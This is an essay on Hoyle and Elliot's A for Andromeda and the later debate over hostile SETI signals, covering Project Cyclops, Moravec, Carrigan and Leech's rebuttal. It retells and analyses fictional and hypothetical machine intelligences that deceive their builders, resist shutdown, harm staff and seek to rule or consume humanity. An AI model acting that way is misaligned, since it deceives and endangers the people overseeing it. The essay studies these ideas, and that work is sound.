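# Fred Hoyle's A for Andromeda and the Idea of Hazardous Alien Messages

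## The 1961 story and how its message takes control

*A for Andromeda* is a British science fiction serial that BBC television broadcast in seven weekly parts from 3 October to 14 November 1961. The astronomer Fred Hoyle supplied the idea, and John Elliot, a BBC writer and producer, turned it into scripts. In the story, British scientists pick up a radio signal from space, find that it contains plans for a computer, and build the computer. It then gets its builders to create a human-like agent for it and begins to take over. From the 2000s onward, a few physicists and writers on catastrophic risk seriously argued that a real signal could do something similar.

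A hazardous alien message could be a virus or a Trojan horse. A message virus is a signal whose data would run as code on the receiver's computers without anyone choosing to run it. A Trojan-horse message does harm only if its recipients choose to build the machine or run the program it describes. Hoyle's signal is a Trojan horse, as is the "SETI-attack" that the risk researcher Alexey Turchin described half a century later. The physicist Richard Carrigan, who wanted astronomers to decontaminate incoming signals, had both dangers in mind.

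### Listening for signals before 1961

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, consists mostly of scanning the sky with telescopes for artificial signals. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, physicists at Cornell University, published the first realistic plan for it in *Nature* in September 1959. Cosmic Search (1979), a magazine about SETI, reprinted the article for the article's twentieth anniversary. Cocconi and Morrison reasoned that only electromagnetic waves could carry a message across the galaxy and that radio was the sensible band. They picked 1,420 megacycles per second, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits, because every observer in the universe would know it. They thought a message would probably run for years before repeating, and that it might include a sequence of prime numbers to show that it was artificial.

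Cocconi and Morrison assumed that a friendly, older civilisation had opened a channel long ago and was waiting patiently for the reply that would announce a new member of "the community of intelligence". They did not consider in their article that a message might do harm. In *Interstellar Communication*, a lecture from October of the following year, Morrison (1960) repeated in nearly the same words the article's claim that near some star like the Sun there is a civilisation with technical powers much greater than ours.

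In April 1960, as the blog Centauri Dreams recounts, the radio astronomer Frank Drake used the instrument at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen to two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. Both were on Cocconi and Morrison's list of seven Sun-like stars within fifteen light years. Drake named the search Project Ozma, after the princess in the Oz books. That week, TIME called it a small first step in an effort that might take "one year or 10,000". Drake found no alien signal, but Project Ozma gave Hoyle the starting point for a television story.

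Project Ozma was passive SETI, which means listening without sending, whereas METI means deliberately transmitting to possible listeners. People who worry about contact tend to worry about transmitting, but the plot of *A for Andromeda* depends on people receiving a signal and acting on it, not on replying. An early reviewer in the *Books* column of Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* nevertheless assumed that the worry was about transmitting. The reviewer asked whether an astronomer who intercepts a message should answer back, and offered the novel as a picture of what might happen.

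### Who wrote what, and what survives

Hoyle was then a professor of astronomy at Cambridge, famous for explaining how stars make the chemical elements and for defending the steady state theory, which held that the universe had no beginning. He had coined the phrase "Big Bang" for the rival theory. The BBC had wanted to televise his novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), but he had already signed away the film rights. Norman James, a BBC designer, learned that Hoyle would like to write something new for television, and Hoyle outlined a story to Elliot and others. The BBC offered 250 guineas for it in June 1960, Hoyle asked for 1,000, and they settled on 700.

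Elliot delivered draft scripts in March and April 1961. When a publisher asked about a novel, he replied that the concept was Hoyle's but that the characterisation, dialogue and plot structure were his own. Hoyle had pictured Andromeda, the machine's agent, as androgynous; Elliot made the character a young woman, and the part went to Julie Christie, then a drama student. Elliot also wrote most or all of the novel, which appeared in February 1962 with Hoyle's name first. The blogger at Oikofuge, who has also reviewed Hoyle's solo novels, finds its narrative voice different from theirs. Elliot therefore probably devised much of what the characters do about Hoyle's central device.

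The first episode drew 7.5 million viewers and the last 12.9 million. The BBC then discarded its copies. Episode six survives almost whole, along with clips from four other episodes, a sound recording of the seventh, photographs taken off the screen during all seven, and the shooting scripts. The novel is closer than the broadcast series to Elliot's first scripts, which he wrote for half-hour episodes before the BBC lengthened them to 45 minutes. The two versions tell the same story, with some minor differences.

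### From signal to machine

The serial is set in 1970. A new radio telescope at Bouldershaw Fell in England picks up a signal shortly before its official opening. John Fleming, one of the telescope's designers, realises that the signal is a computer program. Using an ordinary computer in London, he decodes enough of the message to see what it contains. The message has the same contents in the novel. *Static Connection* (Nicoll, 2018), a review of the book, lists them as the design for a computer of unparalleled power, a program to run on it, and data for the program to use.

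The scheme is workable because the message includes a design for the computer that runs its program. A program is useless without the machine it was written for, and the senders cannot know what machines their listeners own. In a passage of the novel that Oikofuge quotes, a government minister asks whether beings who have never had contact with us are likely to have sent a program for a type of machine we happen to possess. Fleming answers that we do not possess one. The recipients need only be advanced enough to build the machine from the design. A message virus would have to run on whatever computer happened to receive it.

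The story explains little about how anyone could work all this out from a string of pulses. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2014, complained that it leaves out the nature of the code, the decryption and the workings of the computer. The complaint is fair, and the rest of the story depends on people decoding the message.

Accounts disagree about where the signal comes from, but the novel's senders most likely live in the Milky Way. Nicoll gives the source as a star in the direction of the constellation Andromeda, which would put it inside our own galaxy, and the book description on Risingshadow's *A for Andromeda* page gives a distance of two hundred light years. The minister in the novel is not an astronomer, but his phrase "some distant part of the galaxy" agrees with both. For the serial, SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda* entry gives the Andromeda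 Galaxy, a separate galaxy about two and a half million light years away. Other sources confuse the two locations. An online synopsis, *A for Andromeda*, gives two hundred light years but names the galaxy, and the Caltech reviewer wrote two hundred million, which fits neither. Publishers' descriptions also differ. SF Gateway's *A for Andromeda* page names the constellation, while Orion Books, which sells the novel and its sequel in one volume, has "the heart of the Andromeda galaxy".

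The distance makes little difference to the mechanism. A signal that arrives in 1970 from two hundred light years away set out around 1770, when nobody on Earth had a radio. A signal from the other galaxy would have set out before there were human beings. In both cases the senders knew nothing about the people who would receive it and could not converse with them in any useful time.

### From machine to agent

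The government builds the computer at a military establishment at Thorness, in Scotland. It builds the machine because of the Cold War. Nicoll notes that Britain in the novel depends on the United States for its defence and has little left to be proud of except its telescope. The blogger at Auxiliary Memory's *Forgotten Science Fiction* thought the book was less about aliens than about technology that might lift a declining power. Because the setting is military, the authorities keep the design secret and store the only official copies in a vault at the base. Meanwhile, Fleming's colleague Dennis Bridger sells information to an international company called Intel, whose name is a coincidence, since the real chip maker was founded in 1968.

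Once the machine is running, it starts to work out what its builders know and what they are made of. The Caltech reviewer gives the fullest account of this part of the novel. The computer prints figures that the scientists identify as the relative spacings of the energy levels of hydrogen. When they feed this information back, it prints a description of carbon, and after that of protein molecules. The senders need no knowledge of Earth, because the machine can question its builders on the spot instead of waiting centuries for answers to cross space.

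A biologist, Madeleine Dawnay, joins the team, and the computer gives her instructions for making living cells. Fleming objects, but Dawnay goes ahead and produces a primitive creature with one huge eye that can communicate with the machine. The staff nickname it Cyclops. In the serial, Fleming works out that two terminals beside the computer's display can affect the brains of people near them. Christine, a young assistant, falls under their influence, grasps them, and dies of the shock. The authorities attribute her death to an accident, according to the online synopsis.

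The computer next gives instructions for making a human embryo, which grows within months into a woman who looks like Christine. Nicoll describes Christine's death in the novel as a destructive scan that supplied the design. The scientists name the woman Andromeda. She talks to people in a way they find easy to accept, and she remains under the computer's control.

### From agent to indispensable asset

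A foreign power, the Soviet Union in Nicoll's account of the novel, has been sending orbital missiles over Britain as a show of strength. Andromeda designs an interceptor that works. She also produces an enzyme that heals injured tissue, and the government wants her for industry as well as defence. In the serial, the government signs a trade deal with Intel for the rights to the enzyme. Switching the machine off on the advice of one bad-tempered scientist would now mean giving up a missile defence, a medical breakthrough and a good deal of money.

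Fleming keeps warning people, and the authorities take away his access. Dawnay, who now has doubts too, helps him by entering a program meant to convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda finds and reverses it. The computer then corrupts the formula for the enzyme, and Dawnay and her assistants fall ill; in the synopsis, some laboratory staff die. Fleming works out the correct formula and saves Dawnay. But by the time the senior scientists agree that the project must stop, the military is running it and the scientists no longer have the power to stop it.

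Andromeda is the main source of information about the machine's aims. In the serial she tries to kill Fleming, fails, and then admits to him that the computer has enslaved her and that its goal is to rule the human race. In the novel, according to Nicoll, she openly discusses with him the plan to replace humans with the computer's creator, and she sees no flaw in the argument that humanity was finished once it had built the machine. Auxiliary Memory's reviewer read the same book differently, thinking that Fleming destroys the computer before its real mission is revealed and that Hoyle and Elliot avoided the question of what the aliens want. The two readings are closer than they seem, because Andromeda explains what the machine intends to do but not why anyone would send it.

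Fleming gets into the computer room and attacks the machine with an axe. Andromeda, freed from its control, burns the copies of the message. The signal from space has already stopped, so nobody can record it again. The two flee to an island, where she falls into a deep pool in a cave and apparently drowns, and soldiers bring Fleming back.

Very little in this chain requires force. Until the computer is built, every step is a choice that somebody in authority has reasons to make. Nicoll, writing in 2018, thought the method was "quite reasonable" for anyone who wanted to invade another world, and added that it would explain the Great Silence, the puzzling absence of signals from other civilisations. Auxiliary Memory's reviewer was less sure about the first step and wondered whether people would really follow such instructions without a long exchange of messages to get to know the senders. In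 the story they do, because the government fears falling behind in the Cold War and will not wait the several centuries such an exchange would take.

Karpathy also objected to the machine's tactics. He wrote that a clever computer would not kill people early on, but would be very friendly and lull everyone into a false sense of security. This seems right as criticism of the novel, but it does not make the idea less alarming. Christine's death and Dawnay's illness give Fleming evidence against the machine. If it had waited to harm anyone, he would have had only a suspicion, which the government had already shown it would dismiss.

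### The sequel changes the motive

*The Andromeda Breakthrough*, again by Hoyle and Elliot, ran in six parts from 28 June to 2 August 1962, and the BBC still has all of it. A novel followed in 1964. Andromeda, now played by Susan Hampshire, has survived the pool. The company Intel kidnaps her, Fleming and Dawnay and takes them to Azaran, a small oil state in the Middle East, where it has built a duplicate of the computer. Burning the message at Thorness had not prevented this because the information had already leaked.

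The characters also face a worldwide disaster. Dawnay's earlier work from the computer's instructions has released a destructive bacterium, and the weather, which has steadily worsened since Scotland, turns out to be part of the plot. Dawnay makes a second bacterium that wipes out the first. The first serial hardly deals with this kind of harm, in which a product of the message escapes and does damage by itself, whether or not a hostile computer is still giving instructions.

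The larger change concerns the senders. According to SF Gateway's *Andromeda Breakthrough* page, Fleming wants to learn why they transmitted the message and how people might control the machine. He learns both. The story also shows one of the senders, an intelligence that sits in a fixed machine or habitat and is fed through pipes. Oikofuge's reviewer disliked all this. He thought the new account of the computer's motives was an unconvincing revision of the first book, meant to deliver a moral about science and scientists. He also suspected that Elliot did not share Hoyle's belief that the world would be better off with scientists in charge.

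Whether or not the sequel is convincing, it makes it hard to cite Hoyle simply as the man who warned that aliens would attack by radio. The same design that causes a disaster at Thorness becomes something people can learn to manage in Azaran. A character in the first novel already leans this way. In a passage quoted by a Goodreads reviewer, the character predicts that people will one day create a higher, probably inorganic, form of intelligence, design it for their own good, and hand over control to it. On this view, the Andromeda machine is objectionable because somebody else designed it.

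### Did Hoyle believe it?

Outside his fiction, Hoyle sometimes sounded much like Cocconi and Morrison. Arthur C. Clarke, in an article reproduced at Galactic Journey, reported Hoyle's view that a galactic communications network might already link thousands or millions of worlds. About fifteen years after the serial, Hoyle argued in *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe* that radio was the only feasible way for creatures around different stars to communicate. He was glad of this because, if physical travel between the stars were easy, the first species to manage it would probably fill the galaxy. If such travel is impossible, creatures in one planetary system cannot interfere with the physical development of those in another, and many kinds of intelligence can flourish.

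*A for Andromeda* is a counterexample to that argument, and Hoyle does not mention it in the article. He even wrote that intelligence comes out of aggressive competition, so an intelligent animal anywhere in the galaxy must be aggressive. Combined with radio contact, that idea comes close to the plot of the serial. Hoyle instead concluded that aggression mainly threatens the species that has it. He thought that most intelligent species probably destroy themselves, and that the few that survive can expect millions of years and would not hesitate to search for others. He wanted readers to face the dangers of overpopulation and the exhaustion of resources. Nothing in the article suggests that he thought a signal could be dangerous, so any case that he seriously feared one would need other evidence.

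### Was it the first?

By 1961, radio signals from other worlds were an old subject in fiction, and so was the idea that such a signal could be a trap. Edmond Hamilton's "Monsters of Mars", the lead story in the April 1931 issue of Astounding Stories, describes a Trojan-horse message thirty years before A for Andromeda. A university physicist picks up dots and dashes from Mars and moves to the coast of Maine to study and answer them. He and the senders begin with numbers and are conversing steadily within months. The Martians ask about Earth's climates, peoples and weapons but say little about themselves. They then propose an exchange of visits and send instructions for a machine that can transmit and receive matter by radio. The Americans build it in a few weeks, test it on a guinea pig, and send three men through. The men learn on arrival that the Martians needed only a receiver on Earth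 to invade.

Auxiliary Memory's reviewer compares Hoyle's story to the 1955 film *This Island Earth*, which has a milder premise. Scientists in the film follow instructions to build an alien machine, and the task turns out to be a test of whether they are worth further contact. In SF Encyclopedia's *SETI* entry, David Langford and Brian Stableford list several more stories on the general theme from before Project Ozma, including Gerald Kersh's "The Copper Dahlia" (1949) and Bernard Glemser's *Hero's Walk* (1954). They credit *A for Andromeda* with "setting the pattern" for transmissions that persuade the recipients to do or build something undesirable, but they don't claim it was the first such story.

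Unlike Hamilton's Martians, Hoyle's senders never leave home and never hear from Earth. The Martians are close enough to talk with their victims at length by radio, which they use to get a door built so that they can come through it in person with ray-tubes. Hoyle's signal contains everything needed for the conquest, including the intelligence that will direct it, except the materials, which the victims supply.

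## How scientists and novelists used the idea, 1962 to 1988

Ten years after the serial, a study team working for NASA listed something very like its plot among the risks of contact. Barney Oliver and John Billingham led the study, Project Cyclops, in 1971. The team designed an array of as many as 2,500 radio telescopes to search for signals from other civilisations. Nobody built it. According to daviddarling.info, a science reference site, the reason was the price of $6 billion to $10 billion. According to the SETI League, which helped to reprint the team's report in 1996, NASA had distributed 10,000 copies by then, and probably every major figure in SETI had started out by reading it.

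### Project Cyclops on subversion

The Cyclops team sorted the possible hazards into invasion, exploitation, subversion and cultural shock. They gave little weight to the first two. They argued that travel between stars probably takes so many resources that only an extreme crisis would justify a mass migration, and that a civilisation fleeing a dying star would look for an empty planet rather than fight for an inhabited one. If travel is easy, aliens can survey the galaxy directly, and radio silence will not hide the Earth. The team gave even less weight to the fear that aliens might keep people as pets or eat them, and added in a footnote that differences in biochemistry might make humans deadly poisonous.

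They took subversion more seriously and called it "more subtle and plausible". Aliens who pretended to teach or help might get people to build devices that let the aliens take control. The team's example was a computer-controlled biochemistry experiment that creates the aliens' own life form on Earth. They saw no limit to the threats one could imagine, given "treachery on their part and gullibility on ours". Their discussion of subversion is one short paragraph, and the only defences it offers are security measures and a healthy degree of suspicion.

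The example is very close to the middle of *A for Andromeda*, where the computer gives Dawnay instructions for living cells and then for an embryo. The team named neither Hoyle nor the serial, and gave no source for the example. They had mentioned science fiction a few paragraphs earlier, but only to say that invasion is a recurrent theme in it. Somebody on the team may well have known the story, since an alien organism made under a computer's direction is a rather specific idea.

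The team favoured searching anyway, because they expected to learn a great deal. A round trip for a radio signal would probably take a century or more, too long for conversation, so they expected each side to send a long account of its planet, its history and its most important knowledge. Civilisations might have been passing on these accounts for billions of years. This "galactic heritage" could include the natural histories of countless planets and pictures of galaxies taken by long-dead races. Above all, the team hoped to learn which forms of society are best at preserving themselves. They doubted that the shock would be violent, because the information would arrive slowly. They also argued that no human culture had ever dominated another by radio alone.

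The team concluded that the benefits would very probably far outweigh the risks. They could not see how detecting a signal would endanger anyone. They thought the risk began when people responded, so they wanted a national or international debate before anyone replied or set up a powerful beacon.

This fits badly with what they had written about subversion. People can build what a message describes without replying to it, as they do in Hoyle's story. The team had introduced all four hazards as consequences of revealing that humans exist, but a broadcast aimed at nobody in particular would be enough for subversion. They were right that detection by itself is harmless, but subversion would work through the same teaching they hoped to receive. Slow signals also give little protection once a machine like Hoyle's is running on Earth.

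### Dawkins and control across a delay

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), a popular book that explains evolution as competition among genes, the zoologist Richard Dawkins retold *A for Andromeda* and credited it to Hoyle and Elliot. He said the novel never spells out its most important scientific point, and he supplied it himself.

Dawkins asked in what sense the senders control anything that happens on Earth. In his retelling they live 200 light years away, so they would not learn for 200 years that anyone had built their computer, and they cannot correct its mistakes. The computer makes every decision by itself. The senders influence it only through the program, which they wrote beforehand for a world they knew nothing about.

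A fixed list of actions would therefore be useless. Dawkins compared the program to one that plays chess. The programmer cannot store a reply to every possible position, so he gives the computer rules for finding good moves in positions he has never seen. The alien program would need to be far more flexible, and it would also have to take in information about the planet that received it.

Dawkins thought genes were in a similar position. Genes affect a body by controlling which proteins it makes, which is slow because an embryo takes months to grow. When an owl passes overhead, a mouse has to move within a fraction of a second, too quickly for its genes to affect the response. But genes can influence how the mouse's brain develops, and the brain then makes the decisions. The delay comes from slow chemistry instead of distance, but in both cases all the instructions have to be in place before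 the event. Dawkins noted one difference, that genes are the message as well as the senders.

Dawkins borrowed the story to explain how genes could shape behaviour that they cannot direct from moment to moment, not to warn about SETI. But his account is the clearest statement from these years of what Hoyle's signal would have to contain. It would need a program that can pursue its makers' aims in circumstances they did not foresee. Later writers who worried about alien AI had something close to this in mind.

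This also means the senders need not be alive. James Gunn used this idea, without the menace, in his novel *The Listeners* (1972). According to Cooper's *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (2026), the novel has a signal arrive from a planet of the star Capella, and people eventually download everything the Capellans knew. The Capellans are extinct, but automatic systems have kept transmitting.

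The comparison with genes fails in one important respect. Natural selection has tested genes over an enormous number of generations and kept those whose effects worked, but Hoyle's senders have to get their program right without ever seeing it run on a foreign world. A message could go through something like natural selection only if it were copied from world to world and the successful versions spread.

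### Moravec's self-copying program

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a message that copies itself in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of machine intelligence. He believed that a human mind could be a program. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, imagines a robot surgeon that works down through a patient's brain, simulating each layer on a computer, checking the simulation against the living tissue, and then removing the tissue. The patient's mind ends up running on the machine, where it can be copied, sped up, or sent between planets as a laser message. Someone who wanted to visit life on a neutron star could have a robot built there, transmit their mind into it, and later beam the mind home with its new memories.

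In that example the traveller arranges for a machine to receive him, but in the hostile version in *Mind Children*, the message gets strangers to provide one. Turchin summarises this version in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. People searching for signals download a program containing an artificial intelligence, which wins its new owner's trust by promising fresh opportunities. It then makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts, and uses their planet's resources to transmit "child" copies towards other planets, where the process can repeat. Turchin compares this to a virus or a digger wasp, whose larvae feed on prey their mother has paralysed, and considers it "horrible, but plausible".

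The early steps of Moravec's scenario match Hoyle's. The main difference is that Hoyle's computer then sets out to rule the human race, while Moravec's program gets itself retransmitted. Hoyle's first story leaves the senders' reasons open. Moravec's scenario needs less explanation, because a program that causes its own retransmission will become common whether or not anybody still benefits from it, just as a flu virus spreads without doing anyone any good. Somebody must have written the first such program, but that person's reasons may have stopped mattering long ago.

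Turchin calls the scenario similar to Hoyle's but does not say that Moravec took it from Hoyle. *After Life* includes neither the SETI scenario nor any mention of Hoyle. Moravec could also have reached the idea independently, since he thought that minds are programs and that programs can travel by radio, and the scenario requires little more than that. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that he borrowed from Hoyle.

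The Cyclops team had imagined a similar process, and they were pleased with it. It came from their estimate of how long a search would take. The chance that any given star has a transmitting civilisation depends on how long civilisations keep transmitting. The team calculated that if nobody had made contact yet and each civilisation transmitted only for as long as it searched, a search at 1,000 seconds a star would take more than 560 years. But if civilisations that made contact joined a galactic community and ran beacons to help newcomers find it, for an effective transmission time of about 100 million years, the search would take between a day and four months, depending on how many stars were suitable.

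The team wrote that such communication has "some of the attributes of life itself". It is hard to start but tends to perpetuate itself, so only one of millions of attempts need have succeeded. Their hopeful figure depends on contact turning listeners into transmitters, and Moravec's program works the same way. The Cyclops civilisations transmit because they have gained from contact and accept a duty to others, whereas in Moravec's scenario the planet transmits even though the listeners are dead. Either process could fill the galaxy with signals, so finding many of them would not in itself be reassuring.

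### Messages in Lem and Sagan

Novelists in these years often portrayed the senders more kindly, or were less sure that anyone would understand them. But Carrigan, who later called for decontamination, co-wrote *The Siren Stars*, a novel about a dangerous signal. Fraknoi's *A Selection of Science Fiction Stories with Reasonable Science about SETI* (2026) lists a friendlier example, John Varley's *The Ophiuchi Hotline* (1977), in which transmissions from space help humanity survive an invasion. The list omits Hoyle, but Fraknoi does not claim it is complete. He deliberately left out the Polish writer Stanisław Lem because he finds Lem's work more philosophical than scientific.

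Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968) challenges the assumption that people could follow an alien's instructions. The American government gathers scientists at a secret site in the desert to decipher a signal carried by neutrinos. They use a fragment of it to make a strange substance, and two of them fear that it will lead to a weapon. They never find out what the message means, or even whether they have read any of it correctly. If the task would be as hard as Lem suggests, a Trojan-horse message would fail because its recipients couldn't follow the instructions. But his scientists do make something, and a half-understood recipe might be dangerous even if the sender meant well.

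Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and populariser of science, also wrote about a machine built from alien instructions, but the aliens in his novel *Contact* (1985) do humans no harm. Astronomers find a signal with instructions for a device whose purpose nobody can work out, and some people suspect a weapon or the work of the devil. Governments build it, and it carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the aliens and then brings them home. The travel machine in Hamilton's "Monsters of Mars", by contrast, let the aliens in. Cooper reports that Sagan cited *The Listeners* as an inspiration, and that Gunn had in turn drawn partly on a book about extraterrestrial life by Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii.

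Sagan's characters discuss the danger before they build the machine. In Turchin's summary, they decide that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth could find simpler ways to do it. This is a good argument about aliens who can cross the galaxy, as those in *Contact* can, but a weak one about Hoyle's senders, who can reach Earth only by radio. It also assumes that the aliens would want to destroy life on Earth, whereas Hoyle's computer tries to rule people and Moravec's program tries to take their resources.

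### Are long-lived civilisations peaceful?

Sagan had a more general reason for confidence. According to Cooper, he held that any species that had lasted long enough to spend large amounts of energy on signals to deep space must be peaceful. The reasoning is that a technology powerful enough for such transmissions is also powerful enough for self-destruction, so warlike species tend not to last. Hoyle similarly thought that most intelligent species probably destroy themselves.

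The argument may be sound, but it only covers how members of a species treat one another. A species could avoid civil war for a million years and still care nothing for other species. It might even be at peace because one faction, or one machine, defeated all the others. The Cyclops team made a related argument, that compassion and respect for life go along with intelligence, but immediately admitted that "counterexamples are not hard to find".

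Even if nearly all old civilisations are kind, a single hostile one could broadcast a dangerous message to a great many worlds. This objection shows that the danger is possible, but not that it is likely. If one sender in a thousand is hostile and all of them transmit equally, the first message astronomers find has one chance in a thousand of being a trap. The risk is higher if hostile senders transmit more than friendly ones. Moravec's program might well have that effect, because every planet that runs it becomes another transmitter. Turchin later built an argument on that possibility.

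## Richard Carrigan's call to decontaminate signals, and the replies, 2002 to 2006

The Cyclops team had recommended security measures against subversion without describing any. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, tried to work out what they should be. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), which began as a talk at a 2002 bioastronomy conference, he wrote that signals from space might contain harmful information and suggested ways to decontaminate them. He presented a second paper, "Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?", at a congress in Bremen in 2003. The journal *Acta Astronautica* published it in 2006. By then, newspapers had reported the idea and several computer security experts had rejected it.

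### Quarantine for information

Carrigan compared the problem to biological contamination. Scientists had already discussed how to quarantine material from Mars, in case a Martian microbe harmed life on Earth. The SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), a press release about the dispute, reports that he was also thinking of the handling of the first Moon rocks in 1969. Scientists accept such precautions even though they think an infection very unlikely, and Carrigan wanted them to take similar precautions with signals.

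The comparison is a good reason not to ignore a small risk, but a microbe can escape and multiply on its own, while a recorded signal does nothing until a computer or a person acts on it. However, nobody can lock up a radio signal the way a laboratory can lock up the only sample of Martian soil. If a sender fifty light years away used an antenna 300 metres across and a wavelength of three centimetres, the beam would be nearly 400 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun when it arrived, so any country with a large enough telescope could record the message.

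Carrigan also thought that astronomers were too trusting. "In science fiction, all the aliens are bad," he wrote, whereas in science they are all good and just want to get in touch. Sample (2005) quoted the remark in the Guardian article *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*. Carrigan warned against crediting aliens with human ethics and said that the only framework he had some confidence in was Darwinian survival of the fittest. This is a fair reason not to assume that senders are generous, but it does not give them a motive to attack, because a species leaves no more descendants by wrecking computers fifty light years away. The Darwinian argument works better for Moravec's self-copying program, which multiplies by taking over its recipients.

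### How much a signal can carry

Carrigan's case was strongest on radio. He assumed a channel of about 100 kilobits per second, based on reasonable antenna sizes and transmitter power, and even his main critic accepted the figure. At that rate, a gigabyte would arrive in about 22 hours.

Paul Gilster's *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), a post on his blog Centauri Dreams, lists the sizes Carrigan gave for various kinds of content. The human genome has three billion base pairs, but Carrigan put its effective information content at 0.05 gigabytes. The largest figure covers all the information in the world plus a profile of every living person, including their DNA. The transmission times at Carrigan's rate are as follows.

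| Content | Size | Time at 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, effective content | 0.05 GB | 67 minutes |
| Desktop operating system | about 1 GB | 22 hours |
| An education through graduate school | 1 to 10 GB | 22 hours to 9 days |
| A lifetime of images, one a minute | 1,000 GB | 2.5 years |
| The world's information and its people | 25 billion GB | 63 million years |

A sender could not transmit a whole civilisation this way, but could easily transmit a large program, and the cost seems manageable. *Starry Messages* (Carrigan, 2010), a later paper on the search for alien engineering, cites an estimate that sending one word 4,000 light years between 200-metre dishes might cost about a dollar in electricity. At five bytes per word, sending a gigabyte that far would cost about $200 million. The energy needed is proportional to the square of the distance, so sending it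 fifty light years would cost about $30,000.

Given these sizes, Carrigan warned that a message could easily be too large for its "underlying intent" to be apparent. He wanted people to understand a sender's motives before reading very far, and suggested that, like Odysseus, we might have to "stuff wax in the ears of our programmers".

### The lure and the decoder

David (2003) reported on the Bremen paper for Space.com in *Keeping Watch for Interstellar Computer Viruses*. Another version of the article, *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, gives more of Carrigan's reasoning. He thought a signal would need an attractive advertisement to enlist a host's help. The sender would almost certainly compress the message, and would therefore have to include the procedure for decompressing it. The sender would benefit from making this procedure completely clear, at least at the first level.

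A person who follows a message's instructions for unpacking it is already running an alien program. The program may only unpack pictures, but the recipients will have got used to reading the message by carrying out its instructions. If each layer unpacks the next, they may run a lot of code before they learn what any of it is for.

Carrigan's proposed precautions were mostly procedural. He wanted specialists in computers, languages and signalling to hold a workshop on the impact of messages before the Allen Telescope Array, a new instrument for SETI, began serious operation. He also wanted a protocol like the one for Mars samples. SETI researchers already had a post-detection protocol, but he thought it was meant mainly to avoid the embarrassment of a premature announcement. He looked for ways to "denature" signals, borrowing the biochemists' word for making a protein inactive, and asked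 SETI researchers to build a quarantine into their computer network to stop a harmful signal from spreading. Michael Hippke and John Learned later argued, in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), that no precaution of this kind can be certain to work.

Carrigan worried most about the SETI@home network, which was run from the University of California, Berkeley. It cut recordings from a radio telescope into pieces and sent them over the internet to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Millions of machines had taken part since 1999. He feared that a harmful signal could reach all of them before anyone had looked at it.

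Carrigan was less worried about short messages, and said that people could handle a beacon of under 100 kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without too many precautions. This advice makes more sense if the danger is a program that people choose to run, because they can read through a short one first. It is odd advice if the danger is a virus, because harmful code can be much shorter than that. Slammer, a computer worm that spread around the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long, so more than 250 copies of it would fit in 100 kilobytes.

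### Leech's calculation

Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, published the most detailed reply, *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, through the SETI League in December 2005. He had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Leech accepted Carrigan's claims about radio links but criticized those about computers.

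Leech examined the buffer overflow, the security flaw that hackers on Earth exploited most often. A program sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, to hold incoming data. If the program doesn't check the data's length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory often includes the return address, which is where the processor will continue after finishing the current routine. An attacker writes an input that replaces the return address with the location of the attacker's own code in the buffer, and the processor then runs that code.

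To do this, the attacker must know how the program arranges its memory and which address to insert. Hackers on Earth learn this by studying the program, or by probing it repeatedly and watching how it responds. A sender light years away can do neither, so it has to guess.

Leech made the guessing as easy as he reasonably could. He assumed that the senders knew our computers were binary and used eight-bit bytes and 32-bit addresses, that the astronomers' software was faulty, and that the astronomers recorded every bit. He still allowed for 10⁸ possible memory layouts and 10⁹ possible addresses, which gives each attempt one chance in 10¹⁷. The shortest attempt, 256 bytes, takes about a fortieth of a second to send. Trying every combination at that length would take roughly 80 million years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. With the longest attempts Leech considered,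 4,096 bytes each, trying every combination would take about 1.3 billion years.

All this only gets the processor to jump to the sender's code, which must also consist of instructions that this particular processor can carry out. Leech allowed 800 bytes for a program that first spreads and then does damage, and guessed that 10⁹ sequences of that length would work. He put the total number of 800-byte sequences at roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰. A byte has 256 possible values, so the total is actually 256⁸⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹²⁷. This correction improves the odds for each attempt from one in 10²⁰⁰⁸ to about one in 10¹⁹³⁵, but an attempt would still almost certainly fail.

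Leech's guess of 10⁹ working programs is probably far too low. Any 800-byte sequence that begins with Slammer's code would spread as Slammer did on a vulnerable machine, whatever the other 424 bytes were. There are about 10¹⁰²¹ such sequences, so a sender who only wanted to spread a worm would have one chance in 10⁹⁰⁶ of hitting on working code, which is far better than Leech's odds but still negligible.

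For the worm to spread from one computer to another, its designers would also have to guess the network's rules. Leech listed eleven networking systems that people had used since the 1960s and mostly abandoned. He concluded that a large asteroid was far more worrying than a computer virus from space.

### Other objections to an alien virus

Other security writers had made similar points more briefly. Help Net Security's *The Virus That Came From Outer Space* noted that a program written for Linux will not run directly on Windows, even though humans wrote both. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, called Carrigan's idea the most bizarre "movie-plot threat" to date. The day after the SETI League announced Leech's paper, he updated *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (Schneier, 2005) with a link to what he called a good rebuttal.

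The security company F-Secure pointed to the time signals take to travel. Aliens 25 light years away would have received our 1955 television broadcasts in 1980. A virus they sent back at once would have arrived in 2005, so they would have had to predict the computers of 2005 from the television of the 1950s.

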